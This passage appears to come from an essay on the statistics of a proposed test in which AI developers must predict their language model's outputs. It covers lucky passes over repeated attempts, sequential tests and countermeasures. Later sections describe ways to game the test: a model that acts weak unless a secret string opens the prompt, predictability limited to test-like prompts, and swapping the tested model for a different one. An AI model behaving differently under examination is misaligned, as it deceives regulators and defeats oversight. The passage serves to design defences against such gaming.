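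The guideline also rejects margins set as a fixed share of the existing drug's advantage over a placebo, on the grounds that a large advantage does not make a large shortfall unimportant. A required skill score works the same way as such a margin, since it allows twice the error when the baseline's error is twice as large. Supporters of skill scores can answer that a high baseline error often means the prompts were hard, whereas a drug's advantage over placebo does not measure how difficult a trial was.

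A badly run trial can make two drugs look more alike than they are. The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025), a draft replacement for the 2005 document, warns that this makes success harder in an ordinary trial but easier in a non-inferiority trial. Easy prompts likewise make the proposed test easier to pass, because they make weak and strong predictors look more alike. The best protection in a drug trial is a third group that takes a placebo. An examiner can similarly score a weak predictor, such as the average distribution for each type of prompt, and throw out the test if that predictor also passes.

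### Repeated attempts

If developers who deserve to fail have a 5% chance of a lucky pass, their chance of passing at least once in n attempts is

1 − 0.95ⁿ

The chance of passing at least once by luck reaches 51% at 14 attempts. Turner's rule that each attempt uses fresh prompts stops developers from learning the answers, but it also gives them another independent chance to pass by luck.

A company can also make many attempts before the official one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examines Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks models by asking people which of two anonymous answers they prefer. Some companies could test models there privately and publish only the best result. In a single month before the release of Llama 4, Meta tested 27 private versions there.

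Twenty-seven versions of one model give fewer than 27 independent chances, because they make many of the same mistakes. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, calculate that 27 versions require the same stricter threshold as 5 to 19 independent attempts, depending on how similar the versions are. They also checked 394 claims on another leaderboard that one model was better than the next. Only three had statistical support, even before any allowance for hidden attempts.

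Singh and colleagues recommend that the Arena publish every result permanently and limit the number of private versions, for example to three at a time. A government could do both, and could also divide the permitted chance of a lucky pass among the attempts. If the total is 5% over 14 attempts, each attempt gets 0.36%, so the average must be 2.7 standard errors below the tolerance instead of 1.6. If nobody knows how many attempts there will be, the government can allow 2.5% for the first, 1.25% for the second and so on, halving each time so that the total never exceeds 5%.

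### Tests for comparing forecasters

Economists and statisticians have standard tests for whether one forecaster is really better than another. The best known is the Diebold–Mariano test of 1995. It takes the difference between the two forecasters' scores on each occasion and computes

average difference / standard error of the average difference

A result above about 1.96 or below about -1.96 is significant at the 5% level. The standard error allows for correlation between nearby occasions, because a forecaster who does badly today may do badly tomorrow for the same reason. If the prompts are independent, the test is the same as the paired comparison above.

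The test assumes that the differences behave in much the same way throughout and that the examiner fixed the number of occasions in advance. Stopping early because the result looks good violates the second assumption. If there is no real difference, an examiner who runs an ordinary test at the 5% level ten times as results come in, and stops at the first significant result, has about a 19% chance of wrongly finding one.

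*Comparing Sequential Forecasters* (Choe and Ramdas, 2021) offers a method that stays valid however often the examiner checks. It works like a bet against a claim, such as that the developers are no better than the baseline on average. The bettor starts with £1. If the claim is true, the bettor's expected wealth is at most £1, no matter when the examiner stops. The chance that the bettor's wealth ever reaches £20 is therefore at most 5%, and the examiner can stop as soon as it does. The paper also turns the method into an interval that stays valid throughout.

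It takes a lot of data to establish a small difference between good forecasters. In a comparison of FiveThirtyEight's forecasts with betting odds on 25,165 baseball games, the confidence interval showed the betting odds to be better on average only after about 10,000 games.

The main theorems require a bounded score. Brier divergence is bounded, but KL divergence is bounded only if smoothing limits the penalty. Choe and Ramdas also give an approximate method for unbounded scores. In the proposed test, the examiner could draw prompts one at a time until the interval cleared the margin or the budget ran out. Developers who were about to fail would gain nothing by asking for a few more prompts.

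### Training towards a simple table

None of these statistics help if developers change the model to suit the test. One commenter on Turner's post suggested that a company could train its model to stay close to bigram statistics, a table of how often each token follows the one before it. It could then use the table to predict the model just well enough to pass. Turner worried about gaming in general but not about this method, because it would badly damage the model's performance.

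A rough calculation supports Turner. Suppose the original model's divergence from the table is D and the tolerance is t. For small divergences, the square root behaves roughly like a distance, so the cheapest way to bring the model within the tolerance raises its average penalty on real text by about

(√D − √t)²

This assumes that the original model was the best available predictor of the text. With D at 0.8 and a tolerance of 0.1, the loss rises by about 0.33 nats per token. In Bushnaq and colleagues' experiment, a slightly smaller increase made a model as bad at predicting text as it had been about a tenth of the way through training.

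The same commenter proposed a second version that could carry a much smaller penalty. The company trains a small, simple model and pulls the large model towards it instead. If the two start 0.2 nats apart, the penalty falls to about 0.02 nats. Turner's rule on helpers should prevent this, because the developers would need a small model simple enough to predict but good enough to start close to the target, and nobody is known to have one.

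Another commenter suggested training a model to imitate one particular person, who would then predict its output by saying whatever came to mind. Turner replied that the test requires probabilities, not just the most likely token. The trick is a good reason not to grade only whether the top token is right, since that person might guess it quite often.

### Predictable only in the test

A company could also make its model predictable on the kinds of prompts examiners are likely to use and leave it unpredictable elsewhere. A third commenter thought this would tempt developers who could almost pass. It reduces performance much less than the bigram method does, because the model gets worse only on test-like prompts.

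Developers can adapt a model to a familiar kind of test. Singh and colleagues trained models on varying amounts of Chatbot Arena data and tested them on ArenaHard, a set of similar prompts. As the share of Arena data rose from zero to 70%, the win rate rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. They conclude that companies with more access to Chatbot Arena's data can fit their models to the site instead of improving them in general.

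Fresh prompts are not enough to prevent this if they resemble the old ones. The examiner also needs some prompts of a kind the company could not have anticipated, such as prompts from recent conversations with real users, and must score them separately. Suppose the developers' divergence is 0.03 on familiar kinds of prompts and 0.30 on unfamiliar ones. If a quarter of the prompts are unfamiliar, the overall average is 0.098, which still passes at a tolerance of 0.1. A separate tolerance for the unfamiliar prompts would reveal the problem.

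### A secret string

The most worrying way to game the test, raised by a commenter on Turner's post, is to train a model to behave stupidly unless its prompt begins with a random secret string. The government wouldn't have the string, so it would test only the stupid version, which the developers could easily predict. The commenter compared this to the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which cars ran their full pollution controls only when their software detected a laboratory test. Turner agreed this was a concern.

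The examiner has practically no chance of guessing the string, and the company loses no performance if its own servers add it to every customer's prompt. A fixed tolerance would not reveal the trick. A skill score might, because n-gram rules can also easily predict a very stupid model, but the company could make the fake behaviour just complicated enough to avoid suspicion.

Researchers exposed Volkswagen's emissions cheating by measuring exhaust on the road, and a similar check would work here. The examiner could base the test prompts on the full input that the company's servers send to the model in ordinary use, including any hidden text. A simpler check is to run the tested model and the product on the same public benchmarks. If the product does much better, the examiner has tested behaviour that differs from the product's.

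A company might not need a secret string if it could submit one model and sell another. Singh and colleagues found no guarantee that the version on the Arena leaderboard was the one customers could use. An examiner can compare the two models' output distributions on the same prompts, and a difference well above the noise floor would show that they are not the same model. If the models differ at 2% of positions, a check of 200 random positions has a 98% chance of finding a difference, but it would probably miss a change that affects only rare prompts.

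### Access to the answers

Developers could cheat more directly by running the model on the test prompts. Besides supervision, Chan suggests limits on their time, computing power and access to the model. The limits must be loose enough that a well-understood model could still be predicted. Chan also warns that if the company runs the evaluation itself, it might alter the results to match its predictions. The examiner should therefore collect the predictions before running the model, and should use a copy that the company handed over before anyone saw the prompts.

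### Smaller vocabularies

As Turner noted, the test gives companies a reason to use a smaller vocabulary. In the extreme case, a company could build a model that writes one byte at a time, with 256 possible tokens. An error of 0.33 nats on a token of 4.7 bytes would become an average of 0.07 nats per byte, and the developers would pass at a tolerance of 0.1 without predicting the text any better. The model would need 4.7 times as many steps to write the same answer, which takes more compute but doesn't make the answer worse.

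Measuring the tolerance in nats per byte removes the advantage of using smaller tokens. A skill score also removes it if the baseline uses the same vocabulary, because smaller tokens then reduce the prediction's error and the baseline's error by the same factor.

### A baseline for each target model

Recomputing the baseline for every target model removes much, but not all, of the reward for a simpler model. In these invented cases, the baseline is the most accurate public predictor.

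| Target model | Baseline's divergence | Developers' divergence | Passes at 0.1? | Skill score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.20 | 0.12 | No | 0.40 |
| Simpler for everyone | 0.10 | 0.06 | Yes | 0.40 |
| Close to a public bigram table | 0.05 | 0.05 | Yes | 0 |
| Close to a private simple model | 0.20 | 0.05 | Yes | 0.75 |

Closeness to a table that anyone could use doesn't raise the skill score, but closeness to a private model raises it a great deal, because the public baseline can't match the target there. A sister model trained with the same recipe, including the pull towards the private model, would be a fairer baseline, but the company would have to reveal the whole recipe and someone would have to pay for the second training run.

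Recomputing also removes the reward Turner wanted for making a model simpler for everyone, because the second model in the table passes the fixed tolerance but has the same skill score as the original.

Developers can also raise a skill score by making the baseline's predictions worse. They might train the model to favour certain tokens according to a secret key, so that they can predict the pattern exactly and a public reference model cannot. If this doubles the reference model's divergence from 0.10 to 0.20 while the developers' stays at 0.10, their skill score rises from 0 to 0.5. The pattern would raise the model's loss on real text by roughly 0.1 nats, which in the earlier loss-curve example was like cutting the training compute by more than half. A weaker pattern would harm the model less and could still get developers over a pass mark they had narrowly missed. The pattern would not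 help them pass a test with a fixed tolerance.
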